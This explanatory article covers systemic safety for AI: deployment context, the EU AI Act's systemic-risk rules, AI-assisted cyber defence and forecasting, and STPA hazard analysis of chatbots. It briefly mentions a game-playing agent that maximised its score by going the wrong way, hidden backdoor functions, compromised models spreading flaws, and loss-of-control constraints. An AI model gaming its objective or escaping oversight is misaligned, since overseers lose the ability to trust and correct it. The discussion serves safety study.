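# Systemic Safety for AI: Deployment Context, Cyberattacks and the Stochastic-Parrots Critique

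## Language models and the settings in which they are used

Systemic safety is the part of AI safety that deals with the software that runs alongside an AI model, the institutions that use the model and the people who act on its output. Most AI safety research is model-level safety, which studies the model itself. Researchers test a model for dangerous abilities or train it to refuse certain requests, usually without knowing which hospital, bank or army will use it. Systemic safety researchers look beyond the model because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

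Much of the argument concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and behind the AI agents that now write software and search computer networks for flaws. Following it requires a rough idea of how developers make these models and what happens to them afterwards.

### From web text to a model

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru et al., 2021) defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings. Given some text, the model assigns a likelihood to each token (a character, word or other short string) that might come next. Some models instead fill a gap, using the text on both sides of it. Claude Shannon proposed the idea in 1949, and by the early 1980s engineers were using language models in speech recognisers to help choose among candidate transcriptions.

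A model that predicts the next token can also score a whole text, because the probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, raises the probability that the model gives to real text. At each token, the training program computes a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "dose" follows "the nurse checked the", a model that gave "dose" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to lower the penalty, and repeats this over a huge number of passages. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it.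 But the penalty depends only on which token came next, so training treats false or insulting sentences the same way as true or courteous ones.

Language models changed mostly in scale in the years before 2021. The larger version of Google's BERT, released in 2018, had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes. The older models predicted each word from about five preceding words or fewer. Transformers, the kind of neural network used in BERT and GPT-3, take in far longer stretches of text, so their output can seem coherent over whole paragraphs.

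Text in such quantities comes mostly from the web. According to Bender and colleagues, OpenAI assembled the training data for GPT-2 from pages linked on the discussion site Reddit. For GPT-3, it started with Common Crawl, an archive of web pages gathered over eight years, and trained a classifier to pick out the documents most similar to those used for GPT-2. It then added Wikipedia and a collection of books. About 7 per cent of the result was in languages other than English. OpenAI had therefore made many choices about what GPT-3 would learn from before anyone built a product on it.

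After pretraining alone, a model only continues text. If it is given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, refuses and behaves. Methods differ between developers, but they typically begin by training the model on example answers that people have written or selected. They then have the model produce several answers to the same request, have people or another model rank them, and adjust the parameters to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the ranking. All of these steps modify the parameters that pretraining produced.

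By early 2026, developers were increasingly looking to post-training to improve models' abilities, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a German news site's account of an international scientific review. The models that Bender and colleagues discussed in March 2021 were pretrained, and researchers either used them as they were or fine-tuned them (trained them a little further) for a single task, such as answering questions about a passage. General post-training for helpfulness and refusals became standard only later, and anyone who applies their paper to a current chatbot has to allow for that.

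### From a model to a product in use

In early 2023 ChatGPT was a product, and the model inside it was GPT-3.5. Everyday speech and a good deal of law fail to distinguish between the two. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". For today's neural networks, they propose defining a model as trained parameters and an architecture, meaning the layout of the network, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

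The parameters of GPT-3.5 do nothing until software runs them. In a chatbot, the software puts a block of instructions, which the user does not normally see, before the user's message, adds the earlier conversation and runs the model on the whole text. Filters may block the answer before it reaches the screen. Most other features also work by adding text to the model's input, so the parameters need not change. To use a company's own data, the software looks up relevant documents and pastes them into the text. To provide a tool such as web search, it adds instructions that describe the tool and the wording that calls it. When the model outputs that wording, the software runs the search and pastes in the results. An agent is a product that repeats this loop for hundreds of steps towards a goal, with little supervision, and it can use the same parameters as the chatbot.

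The deployment context covers who uses a model, for what, with which tools, checks and incentives, and who is affected. In a hypothetical example, a clinic has a chatbot draft 1,000 letters to patients a month, and one draft in 200 gives a wrong dose. If nobody reads the drafts, about five patients a month get a letter with the wrong dose. If a nurse reads every draft and catches four errors in five, about one patient does. If the nurse stops reading closely after months of good drafts, the number rises back towards five. A test of the model alone would give the same result in all three cases, because the model and the product are identical.

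A deployer is an organisation that puts a model to a particular use, and often it did not build the model. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, divides the roles more finely. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "downstream provider" as a provider of a system that integrates a model, and a "deployer" as one that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that sells letter-writing software built on another company's model is a downstream provider, and the clinic that uses the software is a deployer. A patient who asks ChatGPT at home what the clinic's letter means is neither.

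Courts and regulators have had to decide whether a fault lay in a model or in the system built on it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case over AlienChat, a chatbot application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developer rather than the model's, reasoning that components of the system had elicited the output. Italy's data protection authority faced roughly the reverse problem in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. Service resumed after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the restrictions applied to the service and did not address the data that may already have been embedded in the model.

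A company can also use the distinction as a defence. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition firm, told regulators that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of faces. The firm continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, though Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law.

Bender and colleagues had briefly discussed the same boundary in a footnote. They observe that a larger system can steer a language model's output towards a certain style or topic, but this does not give the output a speaker who means what it says. One test they suggest is whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

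### Systemic safety, system safety and systemic risk

The vocabulary of the field contains three near-identical terms with quite different meanings, and the clinic helps to keep them apart.

*Systemic safety* is work that reduces hazards in the setting where people use AI. The term comes from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which describes it as "reducing deployment hazards" ("ML" is machine learning, the family of methods that includes language models). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) paraphrases it as the safety of the larger context in which a system is deployed. At the clinic, systemic safety would include securing the computers that run the chatbot, so that an intruder cannot rewrite its instructions. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* defines the research area more narrowly, as the use of machine learning to reduce such hazards,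 though it calls its list of topics incomplete and says policy work is also needed.

*System safety* is an older engineering discipline, with roots in fields such as military aviation. Its practitioners treat safety as a property of a whole system and its controls rather than of any one part. At the clinic, the system would include the chatbot, the nurse, the nurse's workload and the procedure for reporting a wrong letter. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on this tradition when they cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense by Frola and Miller, who observed that about 75 per cent of the most critical decisions for a system's safety come early in its development. The two terms overlap, since both cover the conditions in which the nurse uses the chatbot. But researchers can pursue systemic safety as a separate line of work alongside work on the model, whereas a system-safety engineer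 would insist on assessing the model and its surroundings together.

In the EU AI Act, *systemic risk* is a legal category that applies to general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform many different tasks. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build on it.

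Under *Article 51*, a model enters the category if it has high-impact capabilities, as evaluated with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb puts the computation for pretraining at six operations per parameter per token of text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, this gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or roughly 3 × 10²³, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The calculation doesn't include how the model is used, so the model's classification would not change if the clinic dismissed its nurse and left its network unsecured.

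The legal term "systemic risk" mainly concerns the model itself, whereas systemic safety concerns the model's surroundings. The legal definition does, however, count a model's reach and effects on society. The European Commission also has some discretion in designating models as having systemic risk, and it notes in guidance on AI agents that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Act regulates particular uses under other headings. For example, its rules for "high-risk" systems depend largely on a system's intended purpose, which by definition includes the specific context and conditions of use.

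Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal concept, and so builds uncertainty into the law rather than resolving it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 regulation amending the Act, narrowed the definition of a "safety component" and added definitions of smaller companies, but did not change the wording on systemic risk or Article 51.

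### Two papers from 2021

The subject starts from two papers that appeared six months apart in 2021. In March, at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, Bender, Gebru and two colleagues asked how big a language model can get before it is too big, chiefly with social harm in mind. Two of the four worked at the University of Washington. In September, Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, who worked at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, published a research agenda for engineers. It covers robustness (withstanding unusual events and attacks), monitoring (detecting hazards), alignment (giving systems the right objectives) and systemic safety. Amodei and colleagues had published an earlier agenda in 2016, which used a hypothetical cleaning robot to illustrate how accidents might happen. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that they were broadening the scope to risks "surrounding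 the deployment context".

In the section on systemic safety, Hendrycks and colleagues write that policy and governance work "will be integral to safe deployment", citing five works in support, including Bender and colleagues' *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They do not discuss that paper's argument, and in the next sentence they turn to technical research because, they say, most of their readers are technical. Elsewhere they express strong support for work on fairness and ethics but place it outside their scope. Still, both groups thought that a model's accuracy is not enough to predict what will happen once people use it, and Bender and colleagues likewise urged researchers to study how models will form part of "socio-technical systems", in which machines, people, rules and organisations produce an outcome together.

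Hendrycks et al. and Bender et al. disagree about how to prevent harm from AI, and two other groups disagree with both. Hendrycks et al. argue that part of safety work is improving the settings in which AI is used, so researchers should help secure the software and improve the decisions of the institutions that handle AI. Bender et al. trace much of the harm to the choice of training data and uses, and therefore want most of the care taken before anyone builds or deploys a model. System-safety engineers hold that only the whole system of people, machines and rules can be safe or unsafe. Many AI developers would put the safeguards in the model itself, reasoning that a model that behaves well will also do so in settings nobody foresaw.

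## Systemic safety: protecting the setting around AI

Suppose the clinic's chatbot never got a dose wrong as long as its records and instructions were correct. An intruder could still break into the clinic's server and change the records, and the chatbot would go on writing clear, polite letters with the wrong doses. Or a manager who was short of staff might let it decide which patients to see first, a job nobody had tested it for. Training the model further would not prevent either problem. Hendrycks and colleagues argued more generally in 2021 that AI systems are more likely to fail, or to serve the wrong ends, when their surroundings are "insecure or turbulent".

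The other three problems on their agenda mostly concern the AI system itself. Robustness includes making sure that a driverless car ignores a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Monitoring includes searching for hidden functions, such as a face-recognition lock that opens for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. Their example of failed alignment is a program that earned a high score in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

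An appendix to the paper uses a wet floor to show how the four fit together. It treats risk as a product:

risk = how common the hazard is × how exposed people are to it × how badly it hurts them

Systemic safety makes hazards rarer, as a fan does by drying a wet floor. Monitoring reduces exposure, as a warning sign does if people heed it. Robustness reduces the harm from a hazard, much as young adults hurt themselves less than old people when they slip. Alignment makes the AI system itself less of a hazard, and has no counterpart in the wet-floor example. Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk. Someone who thinks the model matters most can therefore still have good reason to work on its surroundings, if the next improvement is easier to make there.

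### Machine learning for cyber defence

AI systems run alongside ordinary software, so instead of fooling the model, an attacker may only need to take over the program that feeds it data or carries out its decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues added that some models may be too dangerous to share, and that their owners will have to keep them on computers thieves cannot break into. They also expected machine learning to help attackers. Hacking took specialist skill in 2021, but a model fine-tuned for it might let many more people try. They called the severity of this risk speculative, though AI agents have since become capable attackers.

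Hendrycks and colleagues propose defences for successive stages of an attack. Before it starts, a model would check a program's code for vulnerabilities and write patches. Once an intruder is inside, another model, trained on the software's normal behaviour, would raise an alarm when a program sends data it should not. Other models would look for impersonators and disguised malicious code, or try to predict the attacker's next step. The researchers would judge such predictions by how early they come, how well the system explains them, what share of the alarms are real (precision) and what share of the attacks they catch (recall).

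Precision is hard to achieve because attacks are rare. If a network has a million events a day and ten are hostile, a detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000 will produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. Fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real, and staff who face this every day soon stop checking the alarms.

Hendrycks and three colleagues wanted this research to be "clearly defensive". Security researchers have long built attack tools to test defences, on the assumption that what helps one side will help the other, but the four thought this might stop being true. If attackers already have many methods that cost them almost nothing, publishing another may help them more than it helps defenders. Hendrycks later co-wrote a forum post that favours detectors but excludes automated penetration testers (programs that break into a system to find its weak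 points).

Defensive work is hard to separate from offensive work. The 2021 list of defensive work includes finding vulnerabilities, but a program that finds flaws is useful to whoever runs it first. A better criterion may be whether a tool depends on something only the defender has. The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, a British government list for grant applicants, suggests tools that exploit the defender's "information asymmetries". A company normally has its own source code, a map of its own network and the authority to install a patch.

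### Forecasts and advice for people in charge

Hendrycks and colleagues give nuclear weapons as an example of a dependable technology that became very dangerous anyway. During the Cold War, misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls that better-engineered warheads would not have prevented. The researchers expected future crises to be similarly risky as armed forces adopted AI, and proposed building tools for the leaders who would have to manage those crises.

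One tool would use news, reports and statistics to estimate the probability of a well-defined event in the next few months or years, such as an epidemic reaching a certain size. Developers could test it on past crises by giving it only data from before the event. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 70 per cent to something that happened scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, while one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

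The other tool would be an advisory system that brings up similar past cases and shows how often each kind of outcome followed. Forecasting helps only with questions that somebody has already thought of, and in a crisis the danger may lie in one that nobody has raised. Later versions of the advisory system might identify who else has a stake in the decision, suggest alternatives and point out trade-offs.

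Hendrycks and colleagues called the whole approach speculative. They warned against over-reliance on it, citing work on risk compensation, people's tendency to take more risks once they feel protected. A leader who trusts a forecast of a 5 per cent chance of escalation may take an action they would otherwise have thought reckless. The follow-up post lists a related criticism from the writer Nassim Taleb, that reliance on forecasts gives a false sense of security about rare disasters.

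### AI forecasting in 2026

The forecasting tool now exists, and by late 2026 AI forecasters had caught up with leading human forecasters on ordinary questions. Two years earlier they had clearly trailed. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly renewed set of 1,000 questions about events that had not yet happened, so no model could have seen the answers. On a sample of 200, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) beat the best language model by a margin far too large to be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that this lead had shrunk to 0.017 Brier points, about a year of progress for the models, and projected parity for November 2026. The institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026, four months before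 the projected date.

Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, replied in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, so the models had caught up with a statistical extrapolation. The institute acknowledges this limitation and planned a new human round for the autumn. But a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, where people and bots answer the same questions at the same time, also suggests that AI has caught up. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot in the latest contest.

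| Contest | Earlier result | Result in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Experts clearly ahead of the best model (2024) | Models level with superforecasters' extrapolated 2024 performance |
| Metaculus, professionals against the top ten bots | Professionals ahead by 20 points per question (second quarter of 2025) | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points, within chance |

An AI system that forecasts as well as the best people may still not do much better than a forecast an institution could look up. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest. On questions with an active market, a minister would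 therefore do about as well by reading the price. AI forecasts add more on questions without one. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest, and that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

The contests also leave out much of what a leader in a crisis needs to know. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American leaders needed to predict how the Soviet Union would respond to a blockade and how it would respond if they bombed the missile sites instead. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. They are hard to score because nobody learns how the option not taken would have turned out. A good Brier score also doesn't show that the people who receive the forecasts make better decisions.

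Forecasting has improved along with general models, contrary to the prediction in the follow-up post. The post described forecasting as only weakly related to general intelligence and well beyond the models of the time, which made it a candidate for dedicated safety research. Specialised forecasting companies lead, but Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. Safety researchers may therefore contribute more by improving how institutions use forecasts, where over-reliance is the concern, than by making forecasts more accurate.

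### From "External Safety" to a government programme

Hendrycks and colleagues first called their fourth problem "External Safety", which the abstract of an early version of the paper explains as "reducing hazards in deployment". They later renamed it "Systemic Safety", but the substance of the section hardly changed. The abstract in the renamed version of the paper has "reducing deployment hazards", while the abstract on the preprint listing, last revised in June 2022, has "reducing systemic hazards". Hendrycks told readers of the Alignment Newsletter that they could think of External Safety as technical research for reducing governance risks.

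Unlike "external", "systemic" suggests no boundary at the edge of the AI system, and the British government soon gave it a much wider meaning. The UK AI Safety Institute's notice *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (May 2024) announced funding on the grounds that the risks of AI depend on the systems and infrastructure around models as well as on the models. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, defines the field as one that aims to understand and reduce "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models".

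Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to secure the surroundings of AI systems so that the systems would not fail or end up in the wrong hands, while the institute wants to protect hospitals, schools and banks from the effects of AI. The two aims overlap in cybersecurity. The institute's tests of dangerous capabilities measure how much a model could help an attacker, and its systemic work is meant to show how vulnerable the power grid or the water supply is to such an attack and how to protect them.

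The institute used misinformation to show applicants which projects were in scope. A project could help people trust legitimate digital content, even where AI output is often unreliable, but training a model to make its output more factual was out of scope. For example, a newspaper might attach a verifiable record of origin to its photographs, which would help readers regardless of which model had produced the fakes. The suggested topics include insurance against AI failures, farming, courts and emergency call handling.

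*Strengthening AI resilience* describes an AI Security Institute grant programme that received more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed these to 82, and the institute chose 20 projects for grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. One project is about how hospitals introduce and oversee language models, and another is about how to investigate systemic AI accidents and learn from them. Britain's workplace safety regulator is studying AI in high-hazard industries. The institute had announced the awards by April 2025 and expected findings within 12 months, but published results are hard to find. So far the programme provides stronger evidence of researchers' interest in this work than of improved safety.

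### Adapting to AI that is already out

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the most developed argument for this broader kind of systemic safety, starting from the spread of AI. The computing for GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. As the number of developers grows, governments cannot easily supervise them all, and some developers will release models without safeguards. Small teams can also strip safeguards from any model whose parameters they can download. Restrictions also hinder good uses, since a model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

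The alternative they describe is adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given what AI can do and who has it. They compare it to adapting to climate change rather than cutting emissions. They divide the path to harm into five steps: a developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Safeguards in the model and limits on its release act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three through what the paper calls avoidance, defence and remedy.

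Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails (messages that trick staff into giving access to a company's computers). In a simplified version with invented figures, a company faces 200 such campaigns a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs £50,000:

200 × 0.1 × £50,000 = £1,000,000 a year

The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, which reduces the number of campaigns (avoidance). Training staff to recognise the emails lowers the success rate (defence). Planting false documents among the real ones makes a theft less damaging (remedy). If each measure halves its own term, the annual loss falls to £125,000. These measures don't change the model that wrote the emails, so unlike any safeguard inside a single model, they work equally well whether a careful developer released that model or somebody stole it.

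Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep adapting by assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. They acknowledge that this can be slow. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI changes much faster. They offer the measures they list as illustrations and do not vouch for them. Later researchers have tried to make resilience measurable. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) would start by defining resilience to a particular forecast shock and the capacities likely to affect it, and then design ways to measure them. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends that framework to companies and AI agents.

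### Does the category have an edge?

If systemic safety includes insurance, schools and farming, its limits are unclear, and people who use the term disagree about them. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses it narrowly, for applying established software-security methods to run AI in secure environments and build it from trustworthy code. The follow-up post by Hendrycks and his co-author uses it more broadly. The post describes the section as using AI for "longtermist or EA goals", meaning the priorities of people who give great weight to the distant future and of the effective altruism movement. The post also adds research on making AI systems more cooperative, partly by giving the models cooperative dispositions, which is work on the model rather than its setting.

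Bernardi and colleagues' definition provides a usable test, which is whether a measure reduces harm without any change to the models or access to them. Hiring a second nurse passes this test, but retraining the chatbot does not. The test also classifies the British misinformation example correctly. A few of the 20 British grants may fail it, since the institute describes one strand as improving AI decision theory so that AI systems make "safer and more aligned choices". Bernardi and colleagues do not keep to the definition themselves, because their defences against losing control to AI decision-makers include alignment research, described as research to ensure that AI systems act as people wish.

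The boundary between systemic safety and model-level work is therefore blurred but usable. There is hardly any boundary between systemic safety and ordinary public policy. Backup power, for example, protects a hospital against storms as well as AI-assisted attacks. This overlap has little bearing on whether a generator is worth buying, but it makes it harder for a funder to work out how much is being spent on AI safety, because almost any spending on sturdy institutions could count.

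### More AI, more dependence

The second objection is that each success puts another AI system into the setting that was supposed to protect people from AI failures, because Hendrycks and colleagues' definition relies on machine learning. Their paper compares the four kinds of safety work to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if the holes line up. Suppose the clinic replaces its nurse with a second chatbot that checks the first one's letters, and each misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one error in 100 gets past both. If both run on the same model and tend to miss the same errors, the figure could be close to one in ten, and the second chatbot adds almost no protection. The paper notes, in its discussion of backdoors, that many products now derive from a single model and that one compromised model could pass its flaw on to all of them.

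Dependence can also build up gradually. Bernardi and colleagues describe institutions that hand decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, then find that its work and records have become too hard for people to check, so they need AI auditors too. The AI Security Institute counts it as over-reliance when an AI system suddenly becomes unavailable and nobody is ready to do without it. It also lists under-reliance as a problem. Defenders who refuse AI tools would have to answer automated attacks by hand, so Bernardi and colleagues want governments to encourage defensive AI. They hope defenders will get the most advanced systems first and use them to fix flaws before widely available models can exploit them.

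The objection is strongest against the 2021 definition. It is much weaker against the broader one, because many of the measures that Bernardi and colleagues list need no AI, such as limiting who can open sensitive files or rehearsing how to restart a power grid. These measures also make it safer to use AI for the others. For example, a government that keeps analysts who can produce their own estimates can notice when its forecasting system has gone wrong, and can keep working if the system fails during a crisis.

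## The view that only a whole system can be safe

System-safety engineers go further than systemic safety researchers and deny that a model can be safe or unsafe on its own. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former safety adviser to NASA, gives the example of a valve. Engineers can test the valve's reliability, the probability that it will meet its specification over a given time and under given conditions. But Leveson's *An Introduction to System Safety* (2008) calls statements about the valve's safety "meaningless" if they leave out the context in which it is used.

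On this view, how often a model answers test questions correctly is a measure of its reliability, but its safety depends on what people do with the answers. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is more dangerous in the mall.

### Accidents in which no part fails

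System safety grew out of the American missile programmes of the 1950s. Each designer looked after the reliability of one component, and nobody was responsible for how the components worked together. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of entering service. The air force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but these missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced many of the losses to design, operations and management.

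Software made such accidents harder to foresee. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe how NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, which was due to land in 1999. The software was meant to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs could also produce false signals, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The programmers had also set the software to start early, to spread the load on the processor. According to the accepted account, the software registered a false signal as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors, engines and software had all met their specifications.

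The traditional way to assess a design is to estimate how likely each part is to fail and then combine the estimates. This works if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone. Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. The lander's process model showed the craft as being on the ground, where cutting the engines would have been correct.

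People act on mistaken beliefs too. In a hospital case that Leveson recounts in *Safety-III*, a nurse did not give a patient a drug needed before surgery. An investigator looking for the first failure would have stopped at the nurse. But the procedure was new to the hospital, similar operations had not required the drug, and nobody had told the nurse about the change. The handover between doctor and nurse did not cover the drug, and the electronic record did not show who was supposed to give it. Disciplining the nurse would have left the next nurse in the same position, and the same omission had happened three times before anyone investigated the conditions behind it.

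Leveson and Thomas class the Swiss cheese model, which Hendrycks and colleagues use for AI safety, as one of the older approaches because it still explains an accident as a sequence of failures. But in the hospital, everyone followed a procedure that was no longer adequate, and no barrier failed.

### A hazard analysis of a benefits chatbot

Leveson's method for anticipating such accidents is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Suppose a city's benefits office uses a chatbot to read claims for help with rent and draft letters granting or refusing the money. A caseworker approves each draft or sends it back, and a payments program carries out the decision overnight. The STPA steps and definitions used in this example come from Leveson and Thomas.

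The analysts first ask the people with a stake in the system which losses they find unacceptable. Managers might name payments to people who do not qualify, or a leak of private data. Claimants would probably name eviction after a wrongful refusal, and perhaps being told a year later to repay money the office should never have sent. If nobody asks the claimants, the rest of the analysis may never address those two losses.

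The analysts next identify hazards. A hazard is a state of the system, such as "the office is withholding money from someone who qualifies", that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A claimant with savings may win an appeal before the rent is due, while one without savings may lose their home. The office can't control anyone's savings, but it can control whether it withholds the money. "The chatbot misreads a payslip" is not a hazard but one possible cause in one component, and analysts who started there could miss the other causes. The analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint, in this case that the office must not withhold money from someone who qualifies. A further constraint requires the office, if it does withhold the money, to discover the mistake and pay before the rent is due.

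The second step is to draw the control structure, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. Managers set targets for caseworkers, caseworkers approve or return the chatbot's drafts, and approved decisions go to the payments program. Drafts, error reports and monthly figures go back up as feedback. Sometimes the drawing alone reveals a flaw. In this office, appeals go to a separate tribunal and nobody tells the caseworkers the outcomes, so a caseworker who approves bad refusals never finds out.

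In the third step, the analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could create a hazard.

| How a command becomes unsafe | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A caseworker leaves a valid award unapproved until the rent is overdue |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | A caseworker approves a refusal although the claimant qualifies |
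| It comes too early, too late or out of order | A caseworker approves a refusal before the claimant's new payslip reaches the file |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The office suspends payments during a check and keeps them suspended after the claimant has answered every question |

Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur. A caseworker might approve a wrongful refusal because the screen shows only the chatbot's summary, which leaves out a second child. Managers might expect 80 decisions in an eight-hour day, which allows six minutes for each, when checking the original documents takes ten. Or the city might raise the income limit in April without making anyone responsible for updating the chatbot's instructions. In that case, every part would still meet its specification, as with the lander. The chatbot would correctly apply the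 old limit, the caseworker would check the letter against that same limit, and the payments program would work as designed.

Scenarios also cover safe commands that have no effect. The caseworker might return a bad draft, but the payments program might still process it because it treats any draft more than a day old as final. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the Mars lander in the same form. The unsafe command is to disable the thrusters while the craft is in the air, the process model wrongly places the craft on the ground, and the cause is a touchdown signal produced by vibration in the legs.

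Of the four scenarios at the benefits office, a more accurate model would help only with the incomplete summary. The others need a realistic target, a named person in charge of rule changes and a payments program that waits for approval. Telling caseworkers to be careful would achieve little. In *Safety-III*, Leveson adopts three conditions from the engineer Jens Rasmussen that a design must meet before people can correct its failures: they need the information to notice a problem, enough time to act on it and some way to intervene. The caseworkers have an incomplete summary, never hear about appeals and cannot stop the payments program.

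Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios the others found and many more, at a much lower cost. But STPA is their own method, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls it labour-intensive and treats its cost as the main obstacle to wider use. The researchers built a tool in which a language model does much of the analysis, then ran STPA on the tool itself. The hazards they found included a report being emailed with unresolved errors.

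Engineers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI models. One such analysis, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), includes the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they fall behind, someone must strengthen them or restrict what the model may do. Checking that constraint requires testing the model, so the whole-system view still needs model tests as one input among several.

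### From missiles to language models

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argued for applying the system safety tradition to AI in a 2022 handbook chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. Dobbe argued that technical choices about a model or algorithm cannot prevent harm on their own, and that designers must also analyse the context of use, the people affected and the institutions around the system from start to finish.

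Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the argument more combatively in *Unsafe at any AUC*. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on a car industry that blamed crashes on drivers. AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into two classes. They contend that benchmarks for bias, safety or alignment all test components, and that good scores are necessary for responsible design but do not establish safety.

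One example given for this view is Boeing's 737 MAX 8. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker aircraft. The MAX 8 version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Another example is a model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients spend less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and would have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

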